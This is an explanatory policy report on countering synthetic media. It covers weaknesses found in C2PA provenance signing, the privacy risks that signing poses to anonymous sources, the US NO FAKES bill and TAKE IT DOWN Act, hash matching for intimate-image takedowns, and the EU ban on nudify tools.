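| Checkers detect tampering with the record | C2PA | Checkers needn't look for revoked certificates, so an attacker can keep using a compromised key |
| Checkers detect changes to the protected part of the file | C2PA | Same weakness |
| Camera and checker agree on the time stamp | The researchers | An attacker can swap one time stamp for another |
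| Conforming checkers agree with each other | The researchers | Two of them gave opposite verdicts on the same image |
| Checkers detect changes anywhere in the file | The researchers | Some bytes lie outside the protected part |

The time stamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the time stamp, so an attacker can replace it. Since an honest authority stamps the current time, a replacement would normally make an old picture look newer. Someone could use this to pass off a picture of last year's flood as current.

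C2PA lets a product leave part of a file out of the hash so that people can delete private details, such as their location, without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location in this unprotected part. The researchers put a false location into one of the phone's pictures, and a conforming checker displayed it without warning.

C2PA also had privacy in mind when it made revocation checks optional. The only method it permits is to ask the certificate authority about a single certificate, which tells the authority that somebody is looking at that signer's work. C2PA forbids the older method of downloading the whole list of cancelled certificates and searching it privately. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA chose the wrong method, because the list protects privacy better. For locations, they suggest additional signatures that would let people delete a location but not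 substitute another.

Some provenance records also become invalid without an attack. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

According to the study's summary, the two goals that C2PA set for itself fail only once somebody controls a signing key, so the result is less sweeping than "fails all five" sounds. But one compromised key can sign any number of fakes, and its holder may be able to share it. The number of people making fakes then matters again, which signing was supposed to prevent.

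The researchers want strict revocation checks, protection for the whole file, time stamps that nobody can detach, consistent results across checkers, independent security audits of certified products, and plainer public statements about what C2PA can do. Until those changes happen, they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### The defenders' reply

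C2PA doesn't appear to have answered the study point by point, but it adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026. Version 2.4, from April, added none of the rest. The Pixel 10 Pro also implements some of the suggestions.

C2PA had already made much of this defence in a September 2025 paper, which argued that its certificates rest on technology with a record of more than 30 years. The researchers don't dispute this, but they fault how C2PA combines the parts. C2PA also said that a signer who adds a time stamp before the certificate expires can keep the record valid for longer. The Arizona picture suggests that not all signers can count on this working.

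C2PA's other main argument was that people shouldn't blame a specification for products that implement it badly. The Conformance Program exists to catch such products, and the Content Authenticity Initiative compares it to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification. This would cover Horshack's exploit well enough, but not the checkers. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the program set no security requirements for checkers and relied largely on companies' own reports, without examining products or source code. In July 2026, three months after the study first appeared, C2PA's guidance still described a listing as an independent signal that a product meets a minimum bar of security.

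Critics also complain that provenance systems are oversold. Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's review of the technology, cites a commentary by the think tank RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a warning against claiming too much for such systems. C2PA can fairly reply that it promises little in its own documents, where it calls Content Credentials no cure-all for misinformation. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that C2PA never designed the system to establish whether content is authentic, but complain that promotional material, including an Adobe video, suggests otherwise.

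The NSA and its partners made the most practical case for signing in 2025. They wrote that new standards take time to mature and that organisations should start now with common uses. The study that advises waiting has a co-author at the NSA, so both positions have support there. They are more compatible than they seem. A ministry that signs its own videos loses little if a checker misreads a date, because a doubtful journalist can telephone the ministry. A court deciding when a stranger took a photograph can't confirm the date that way, so it should wait until the flaws are fixed.

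### Who can sign

People usually sign through a product whose maker has a C2PA certificate, rather than getting their own. Signing costs nothing extra for a hobbyist who has a phone that does it, such as the Pixel 10 or Samsung's Galaxy S25. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) found that, as of April 2026, signing among dedicated cameras was concentrated in the more expensive models.

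A small camera app developer faces more work. To get on the list, a developer must sign a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that the product conforms. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. C2PA's guidance gives no price for a certificate, so the cost to a two-person firm is hard to judge.

Anyone can avoid the wait for a certificate by issuing one to themselves, but a checker will then report "Valid" at best. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) suggests publishing such a certificate on the signer's own website, so that viewers can confirm that the site's owner signed the picture. That would suit an artist like Banksy, who wants credit under a pseudonym. It would do little for someone who films a police beating and needs to convince people who have never heard of them.

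The human rights group WITNESS, which trains people to use video as evidence, worries about anonymous witnesses. WITNESS (2022) welcomed the first version of the standard because it allowed anonymous and pseudonymous signing, but asked what would happen to people without access to signing if viewers believed only signed recordings. Its later report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, includes a scenario that Masnick (2026) retells in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. By default the software attaches those details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. When she sends a newsroom damaging footage,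 meaning to stay anonymous, her details are still attached to it.

C2PA says signing should be optional, but World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products can override such guidance. The paper also quotes C2PA's own study of possible harms, which acknowledges that governments might abuse the system.

Leaving out the name doesn't fully solve the problem, because the certificate can still identify the signer. If a phone signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone can tell that the pictures came from one phone. If its owner then posts one of them under their own name, the others can be traced to them too. The Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new certificate for each picture. However, the issuer can still recognise every certificate it gave out, so a witness's safety depends on the issuer keeping its records private.

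Paquin describes two ways to hide the signer from the issuer as well. In one, the signer's credential produces a fresh proof for each file. The proof might show that the holder belongs to a certain news agency without revealing which member they are. C2PA would have to change its specification to allow this. The other uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The photographer signs in the normal way, then replaces the signature with a proof that it was valid and came from a certificate issued by a trusted authority. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but existing checkers can't read either.

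The filmmaker's best option for now is to strip the entire record, which C2PA doesn't try to prevent, and send the newsroom an unsigned file. The newsroom can check the footage by its usual methods and sign it under its own name, and viewers can then trust the file as far as they trust the newsroom. But if her software also added a watermark, stripping the record may not hide her name, because someone can use the watermark to find a stored copy of the record.

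## The case for a legal right over one's own likeness

A signed record can show which camera or company produced a file, but not whether the person in the picture agreed to appear in it. Supporters of a likeness right want everyone to have legal control over realistic copies of their face and voice. Anyone who published a copy without permission would have to pay the person depicted, even if the copy fooled nobody.

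American law already covers parts of the problem. People can sue for defamation if a fake damages their reputation, but a maker who plainly labelled the clip as AI has a good defense. Copyright protects a singer's recordings, but a cloned voice singing a new song may copy nothing that anybody owns. The closest fit is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the use of one's identity. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says it generally belongs to celebrities and public figures and applies to commercial speech such as advertising. No federal version exists. According to the encyclopedia entry *No Fakes Act*, state protection varies, and the U.S. Copyright Office urged Congress in July 2024 to pass a federal law on digital replicas.

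Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, sponsors a bill that would create such a right. He argues that every American should decide how others use their voice and likeness, now that AI can make people appear to say things they never said, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The idea also appeals to companies, because a right that people can license makes clear whose permission a business needs. TikTok and YouTube back the bill, and The Washington Times (2026) lists OpenAI as an endorser.

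### Where the bill stands

The NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S.4591) is the fourth version in about three years. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) lists a 2023 discussion draft and bills in 2024 and 2025, none of which passed. Senators introduced the current bill on 20 May 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June by voice vote without opposition.

On 30 September the bill's leading Republican supporter, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas blocked it, as Raw Story reported in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The House version had not reached a committee vote when Donaldson (2026) summarised the bill in June in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. The bill lapses if this Congress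 doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

### What counts as a replica, and who owns the right

The committee's replacement text in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers performances the individual never gave and real ones whose fundamental character has been materially altered. It excludes a cartoon of the president, which isn't realistic, and a human impressionist, whose voice isn't computer-generated. Remixing and remastering are also exempt if the copyright holder agreed.

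The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Tell Congress* (2026) that the bill creates a property right in a person's look, voice "and general style". The bill's definition doesn't include style, so the objection overstates the bill's reach, although courts would have to settle how close an imitation must be to be covered.

A company that generates a face for an invented performer may later hear from a real person who looks like it. The committee added a defence for purely coincidental resemblance, but the defence fails if that person is publicly recognised and their likeness has commercial value. A notice that any resemblance is accidental doesn't count as evidence.

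The right belongs to every human being, living or dead. People can't sell it outright while alive, and creditors can't take it in a bankruptcy. After death it passes to the heirs for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they have made authorised public use of the likeness in the previous two years and file a sworn notice with the Copyright Office. Having a recording or film on sale counts as use. The heirs of a singer whose albums stay on streaming services could therefore keep the right for the full 70 years by renewing it twelve times, while a schoolteacher's heirs would normally lose it after ten.

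### Permission in writing

A licence from a living adult can last at most ten years and must include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A clause allowing use in all media for any purpose would probably fail that test. The bill as introduced let an agent or manager sign for a client, but the committee's version requires living adults to sign for themselves.

When a licence ends, works made under it can stay in circulation on the terms already agreed, so a studio wouldn't have to withdraw a film. Licences for under-18s last at most five years, end when the person turns 18, and need a court's approval.

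These limits don't apply to a licence governed by a union agreement that covers digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA's contract, which has rules on why a studio may scan an actor and who may handle the result, would apply instead. That makes sense where a union has lawyers and bargaining power, but it also lets a union accept a licence longer than ten years.

Companies that host generators as online services have developed a quicker form of consent. Sora, a video app that OpenAI launched in September 2025, let users record a short clip of their face and voice, then choose whether only they, people they approved, or everyone could put them in videos. They could withdraw permission later. The recording step made it harder to register someone else's likeness.

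It is doubtful that a setting like that would count as a licence under the bill, because it would let everyone use a person's likeness without specifying the purposes. A 16-year-old would need a judge's approval to validly let a classmate post an AI clip of them, even if both wanted it posted. The classmate would probably not be liable for posting it without approval, because individuals are liable only if they know that the replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. Congress could fix this by writing a simpler rule for casual, unpaid permission.

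Opt-in features also work only if a company controls the generator. Someone running an open-weight model at home can load a stranger's photographs without any opt-in check.

### Who would be liable

The bill's liability clause covers displaying, distributing or transmitting an unauthorised replica, or otherwise making it available to the public. It does not cover producing one, although Donaldson writes that people would be liable if they "produce or distribute" an unauthorised replica. A man who generates a video of his neighbour and keeps it on his laptop would therefore not violate the bill.

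The word "public" also affects which frauds the bill covers. Raw Story reports that Blackburn defended the bill on the Senate floor as a tool against online scams. It would cover a fake celebrity endorsement posted as an advert, but probably not a call in a cloned voice to one grandmother, since the audio isn't made available to the public.

Under this approach, a maker who labels a clip "AI-generated" or "unofficial" is as liable as one who doesn't. This is its biggest difference from watermarks and Content Credentials.

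The bill also covers tools, but only those aimed at a "specifically identified" person. A seller is liable for a product if its main purpose is to copy that person without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller promotes it for that use. Makers of other tools aren't liable for what their users publish. A model fine-tuned to reproduce one actress fits the clause well, and a general image generator is plainly exempt. Nudify tools and voice cloners that work on anybody's photo or recording are harder to classify. They aren't aimed at anyone until a customer uploads a file, so their sellers could argue that the clause doesn't cover them.

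A plaintiff can choose between fixed sums and actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. The fixed sums depend on the defendant.

| Defendant | For publishing a replica | For offering a tool built to copy a particular person |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per tool |
| Organisation that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
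| Online service that didn't | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per tool |

A platform in the last row would reach the maximum after 150 displays of one clip. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful misconduct. Losing defendants would pay the other side's legal fees, while winning defendants would recover their own only if the case was brought in bad faith.

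The person copied can sue, and so can a parent if that person is under 18. A record label with an exclusive contract can also sue over a copy of its artist. Each has three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it.

### Notice and counter-notice

Under the bill, online services aren't liable until they have received a proper notice or a court order, or have deliberately avoided receiving one. The bill counts as an intellectual property law, so it falls within an exception to Section 230, the statute that shields American platforms from most claims over what users post.

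Suppose a singer finds a fake duet on a video site. She or her representative sends the site's registered agent a signed notice that identifies the clip and states a good-faith belief that it is unauthorised and not covered by any of the bill's exclusions. The site must then take it down "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no fixed number of hours, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows 48 for intimate images.

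Sites built on user uploads must also remove later copies that match the clip's "digital fingerprint". This is the main exception to a clause, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), that frees platforms from any general duty to monitor. Platforms choose the fingerprinting method, and the definition allows a cryptographic hash. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so a platform could comply while missing every copy that someone has cropped or saved again. The definition also requires near certainty that a fingerprint won't match the wrong file, which encourages platforms to use exact matching.

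The person who posted the duet can object by sending a counter-notice, but the requirements are heavy. They must sign it by hand in front of a notary and give their address, phone number and email. They must swear that the removal was a mistake and accept the authority of a federal court. If the platform decides to put the clip back, it sends the singer a copy of the counter-notice. Under the bill, restoring the clip is the platform's choice, and it must wait at least 14 days, although Donaldson describes the clip as going back up if nobody sues within that time.

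Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice also faces a penalty of at least $25,000. Failing to consider in good faith whether the clip might be, say, a parody counts as a knowing misstatement. The sponsors modelled this system on the copyright takedown system, which has no fixed penalty of that kind.

Small forums could easily miss the requirement that sites built on user uploads register an agent with the Copyright Office within 90 days. If a site doesn't register in time, courts will presume that it made no good-faith effort to comply. A volunteer who runs a fan forum and has never heard of the register would be liable only after ignoring a court order or dodging a notice, but would then face the liability shown in the last row of the table.

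### The free-speech objections

The bill exempts several uses. News, public affairs and sports programmes may use a replica that is relevant to their subject. Documentaries and biographical works may use one, even with some fictional scenes, as long as they don't give the false impression that the person took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are exempt where they are "consistent with the public interest". Fleeting uses are also exempt. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

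The Cato Institute objects that this is a closed list, whereas the First Amendment protects speech without requiring it to fit a category. The phrases "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" narrow the list further, because the target of a hostile clip can always argue that it was made in bad faith or does the public no good. Cato's best example is from the committee's meeting, where Senator Peter Welch of Vermont said the country needed the bill to stop an AI advert attacking Becca Balint, a Vermont congresswoman, because the advert "was not satire". Balint supports the bill.

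For Welch, a realistic video of a politician saying things she never said takes something that belongs to her, while for Cato it may be an unfair political attack. American courts have long protected such attacks, including many false ones. A court could find that the advert was criticism, but the campaign that made it wouldn't know until the case was over.

Three Republican senators, Mike Lee of Utah, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Cruz, let the bill out of committee but asked for stronger speech protections. Lee warned against inadvertently chilling free speech, and Cruz called legislating in this area "complicated and fraught with peril". When Cruz blocked the bill in September, he asked whether it might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares or The Onion's satire, but he offered to keep working with Blackburn. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, had a separate concern about the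 duties the bill would place on music streaming services, game developers and user-upload sites of all sizes. The committee's text does exclude characters that players create in a video game.

Blackburn replies that the sponsors have already excluded commentary, satire, parody and news. Coons calls the bill a "real compromise", with a counter-notice procedure for people whose posts are taken down by mistake. In September he said it had been through hearings, technical advice and committee amendment, and called it the "most baked, ready-to-go" AI bill.

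The Onion would probably win in court under the satire exclusion. The more serious problem comes earlier, when a platform has to decide how to respond to a notice. Under the bill, the platform pays nothing for removing a lawful clip but at least $25,000 for keeping up an unlawful one. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told Roll Call that this creates a dangerous incentive to remove too much, and it called the counter-notice system unworkable. The bill's text supports the first complaint and much of the second. To file a counter-notice, an anonymous satirist would have to give a name and address to the politician being mocked.

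One clause comes close to fixing this. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a clip isn't a digital replica pays only actual damages. But a deepfake parody is plainly a replica, so the clause doesn't protect a platform that leaves a clip up because it reasonably believes the clip is parody. Extending the clause to cover that belief would give platforms a reason to read notices carefully. Requiring them to restore a clip after an unanswered counter-notice would also help.

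EFF opposes the whole approach. It sees the bill as another layer of censorship on top of existing takedown systems, and wants Congress to target the privacy harms of AI replicas directly. The White House takes a middle position. In its AI framework, which the record labels' trade body RIAA quotes in support of the bill, it recommends federal protection against unauthorised replicas with clear exceptions for protected expression, and asks Congress to prevent people from abusing the system to stifle speech.

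### State laws and Denmark

The bill takes some of its ideas from Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, as Roll Call notes. The Tennessee law protects everyone's voice as well as their image, lets record labels act on behalf of their artists, and applies to sellers of tools whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised copies.

Other states have targeted particular abuses. California's AB 2602 covers contract terms that let a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The state's AB 1836 protects celebrities against replicas in films and recordings for 70 years after death. New York has a similar contract rule and, since 2021, has protected performers for 40 years after death. Illinois added digital replicas to its right-of-publicity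 law and made people liable for knowingly helping to distribute them. Arkansas extended its publicity law to AI copies in 2025.

The NO FAKES Act would replace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. The Tennessee law would therefore survive, as Donaldson notes, and so would the California, Illinois and New York contract rules, which took effect the day before the cut-off. Arkansas's extension came too late to be exempt. State laws on sexual or election deepfakes would survive whatever their date. Companies would still have to check several sets of rules, which is NetChoice's third complaint, although Blackburn told the committee that America needs "one set of rules for AI".

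In June 2025 Denmark's government announced a plan, with wide support in parliament, to use copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face, voice or other personal traits published without their consent. Parody and satire would stay legal. Everyone's protection would last for 50 years after death, and families would not have to show continued use. The draft proposed a start date of 31 March 2026, but anyone hoping to rely on the right would first need to check whether it has been enacted.

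### Finding someone to sue

Every version of the right leaves enforcement largely to the person copied. Suppose a stranger with an invented username posts 30 fake videos of a nurse. The nurse can send takedown notices without a lawyer and without knowing who made the videos, and a large platform would probably remove the videos. Getting compensation is much harder, because she first has to identify the maker.

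Under the bill, she can try to identify the uploader by filing a copy of her notice and a sworn declaration with a federal court. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue a subpoena, and the platform must then disclose any information it has that could identify the uploader. If it has only an email address created for the purpose and a record of a connection through a privacy service, she still won't know who the uploader is.

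If the nurse does find the maker and he is a student, he owes her $150,000 that he doesn't have. He would owe her legal fees too, but he couldn't pay those either, so a lawyer would have little reason to take the case for a share of the winnings. If the maker lives abroad, she may be unable to enforce an American judgment against him even if he is rich. Unlike the nurse, a famous singer has a record label that can sue for her and may think it worth losing money on one case to deter others.

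The right would work better against people between the studio and the stranger, such as an advertising agency that clones an actor without asking, a small firm selling an app that imitates one celebrity, or a video creator who earns a living under their own name. All of them have something to lose and can be found. However, the bill makes platforms liable for the largest sums, since they have a registered agent and the money to pay.

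## The case for acting on platforms, hosts and tool makers

A nurse with 30 fake videos of herself online may never learn who made them, but she can find the site that shows them. That site needs a company to host it, another to register its name, and probably a search engine to bring in visitors. Supporters of acting on intermediaries argue that, however many people make synthetic media, most of them depend on a few companies that have addresses, lawyers and rules against illegal use.

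*Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) describes some of the best evidence for this view, a study by Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan. Over six weeks they collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts, and found 88 sites that were actively hosting nonconsensual intimate imagery, mostly of famous women. They then looked up which companies served each site. Five stood out, all of which forbid illegal use. Cloudflare supplied most of the services, including hosting and delivery. Google provided security certificates and advertising for the majority of sites, Namecheap was the main domain registrar, WordPress supplied most of the publishing software, and Proton ran mail servers.

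The compliance departments at this handful of companies could make it harder for most of the 88 sites to operate. The companies' dominance here doesn't mean that they seek out such customers, since they also serve a great many ordinary websites. WordPress objected that it is open-source software and can't control independently hosted sites. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a separate service, does host sites. Open-weight models and hosted services differ in the same way.

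### The crime of publishing

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) of the U.S. Congress has two parts, one for people who post intimate images and one for platforms. The first makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image of an identifiable person online. When the image is a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show four things:

- The person depicted did not consent to its publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
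- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

If the person depicted is under 18, prosecutors instead have to prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a fake to intimidate or extort someone is also a crime. Consenting to an image being made doesn't count as consenting to its publication.

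This part of the Take It Down Act appears to target the people who post images, not the platforms, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025). It doesn't cover people who make a fake but don't share it. Britain has gone further, with recent legislation on both creating and sharing such images, according to *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by ISD, a think tank that studies online extremism and abuse.

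The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, couldn't distinguish from a real one. A crude face swap may not meet that definition. A maker who stamps "FAKE" across a realistic image might argue that it doesn't either, and courts will have to decide whether the stamp matters.

### The 48-hour duty

The second part has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. The process begins when the person depicted, or someone she has authorised, sends a written request. A valid request needs a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. She doesn't need a lawyer or a court order, or to know who posted the image.

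The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The duty refers to intimate images in general, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, applies it to both real and fake ones. A platform might therefore have to remove a crude fake even if posting it was not a crime.

The FTC enforces the duty and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored the nurse's requests about all 30 videos could owe about $1.6 million. The agency advises platforms to give each request a tracking number. It also announced that it had written to 15 companies before the deadline, including Meta, X, Reddit and Discord.

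The law covers any public website or app that primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, which the FTC interprets to include messaging apps. It also covers any site whose regular business includes publishing nonconsensual intimate images, even if the site chooses all the images itself. Broadband providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish their own material, such as a newspaper with a comment section. The definition has no minimum size, and the FTC can enforce this law against non-profits, so a volunteer's fan forum has the same 48-hour deadline as Instagram.

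Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from legal claims over the removal, provided the circumstances made it appear that the image had been published unlawfully. Unlike the NO FAKES bill, the Act has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for a false request, which is one reason critics object to it so strongly. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that the harm is serious but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

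The removal duty mostly doesn't cover nudify tools. A woman can only report an image that someone has published, and a tool that sends its output privately to the customer publishes nothing she could find.

### Matching copies with hashes

A victim could never find and report every repost herself, but hash matching lets platforms recognise the copies. Exact hashes, the kind used in signed provenance records, would miss any altered copy, so platforms usually prefer to look for reposts with perceptual hashes, which work like the fingerprints that can reconnect a picture to its lost provenance record.

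StopNCII, a free service from the British charity SWGfL, shows how it works:

1. A woman selects the image on her own phone. For photos, the software uses PDQ, a method that Meta published in 2019. It shrinks the picture to a small greyscale version and turns the broad pattern of light and dark into a code of 256 bits.
2. The phone sends only the code, so the image never leaves her device. Nobody can rebuild the picture from the code in any useful detail.
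3. StopNCII adds the code to a list that it shares with participating companies.
4. Each company calculates a code for the pictures on its own service and counts how many bits differ from each code on the list. A common setting treats a difference of 31 bits or fewer as a match.
5. The company checks the matching picture against its rules, and removes or blocks it.

Two unrelated pictures should differ in about half of their bits, or 128. If every bit were an independent coin flip, the chance of a difference of 31 or fewer would be

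P(false match) = Σ C(256, i) / 2²⁵⁶, summed over i from 0 to 31,

which is about 1 in 10³⁷. As with watermark detectors, this figure is too good to be true. Real pictures resemble one another in ways that coin flips don't, and two portraits against the same plain wall start out with a lot in common.

A hash describes a picture and contains nothing about who is in it, so hash matching works well on reposts and badly on new fakes.

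| What someone uploads | Exact hash | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| The reported file, unchanged | Matches | Matches |
| The same picture, saved at lower quality | Misses | Usually matches |
| The same picture, heavily cropped | Misses | Often misses |
| A new fake made from the same photo | Misses | May match if the pose and background stay the same |
| A new fake made from a different photo | Misses | Misses |

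Before generative AI, an abuser usually had a fixed number of intimate pictures of a victim, and a list of hashes could eventually cover them all. Now someone with a nudify tool and a woman's holiday photos can make a new picture whenever the platform blocks the last one. Each new fake takes him minutes, while she has to discover it, report it and wait up to 48 hours for the platform to remove it. Catching new fakes automatically would mean matching her face, which raises problems of accuracy and privacy.

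The Act requires less than this technology can already do. It doesn't define "identical", so a platform could rely on exact hashes, as it could under the NO FAKES bill, and still argue that it had made reasonable efforts. It doesn't clearly require platforms to block copies uploaded later, and it doesn't require them to share hashes. A victim whose picture is on eight sites has to send eight requests, unless all the sites have joined a scheme like StopNCII.

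### The EU ban on nudify tools

The EU has tried to stop non-consensual sexual deepfakes before they are made. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to add a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Nobody may place on the EU market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with narrow exceptions for work such as criminal investigations.

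Providers can break the first ban in two ways. One is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. A nudify service could in theory remain legal, but only if it could reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the photo.

The other concerns general-purpose generators. A provider is liable if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden images without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's examples include refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways of detecting abuse. Safeguards don't have to be perfect, but they have to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. This would cover a chatbot like Grok if it could still undress people in images on request. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, the ban in that case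 applies to the part of the system that generates the images.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images. Generating one by accident doesn't count.

The ban doesn't cover cartoons, invented people, or edits to an existing intimate image that don't make it more revealing. It also doesn't cover realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden, so a tool that puts a colleague in a bikini without asking her falls outside the ban. Private users may not be covered either, because the exemption that frees them from disclosing deepfakes applies to deployers' obligations in general. A marked-up copy of the AI Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows this. A boy who makes a nude image from a classmate's photo at home could probably rely on that exemption, although the ban doesn't shield him from criminal law.

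Open-weight models were the hardest part to write rules for. Before the regulation was finalized, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source providers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse their work. The regulation partly addresses this concern by making the way a provider released its system a factor in judging its corrective measures. According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as a new system.

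Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, alongside the Commission's AI Office. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

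### Search engines, app stores, payment firms and the rest

Neither law contains much about the companies that help people find or pay for these tools, so regulators have to rely on other powers, which vary in strength.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its general law on online intermediaries, requires the largest services, including search engines and app stores, to assess the serious risks they create and take steps to reduce them. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudify apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. In the Commission's view, app stores are often the main route to such apps. An earlier ISD report, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found that searches for "deepnude", "nudify"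 and "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to at least one tool within the first 20 results. On Bing, the first result was a tool for all three terms.

In the United States, search engines and app stores act mainly under their own policies. The 48-hour duty probably doesn't apply to search engines, because they aren't primarily forums for user content. Google told Cole that it lets people request the removal of explicit images from its search results and demotes sites that have many removals.

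Website hosts in the EU have a reason to remove illegal material once someone tells them about it, because the DSA then protects them from liability only if they act quickly. Domain registrars are further from the content, but authorities enforcing the AI Act can use a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks to order internet companies to restrict access to a site. They can do this only if the site's operator has refused to remove the offending content and nothing else will end a serious risk. American hosts and registrars can drop a customer for breaking their terms, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't oblige them to.

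The pressure on payment firms comes mostly from contracts. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to check that the sites document the age and consent of everyone shown. A similar rule for nudify tools would be hard to satisfy, because the person in the photo is usually not there to be asked. The money is worth targeting, since *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimated that the business was worth up to $36 million a year. However, ISD found in 2026 that operators already use complex payment arrangements that help them evade enforcement.

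Model repositories are the least settled case. The EU ban applies to AI systems, while the AI Act treats a model on its own as a component of a system. A downloadable fine-tune that reproduces a particular woman's body may therefore fall outside the ban until somebody builds a working tool with it. The repository is still a host under the DSA and must handle reports of illegal files. In the United States, sites mostly decide for themselves whether to host such models, and Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people was its own policy.

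### When the tools come back

Opponents of this approach expect the tools and sites to reappear under new names or in other countries, and there is plenty of evidence to support them. ISD's earlier research found suspected automated adverts using the names of defunct tools to attract people still searching for them, and thousands of the models that Civitai banned soon appeared on Hugging Face. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that at least two of the ten most visited nudify sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If regulators closed both sites, anyone could build new ones on the same model.

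On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten sites were still available in Germany and Italy. The only one that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU.

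Most of the sites appeared to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated portrait, to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. These results hint at a breach but wouldn't prove one, since the ban protects only real people. The reporters suggest that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photos or a legal way to test them with real photos that people have donated.

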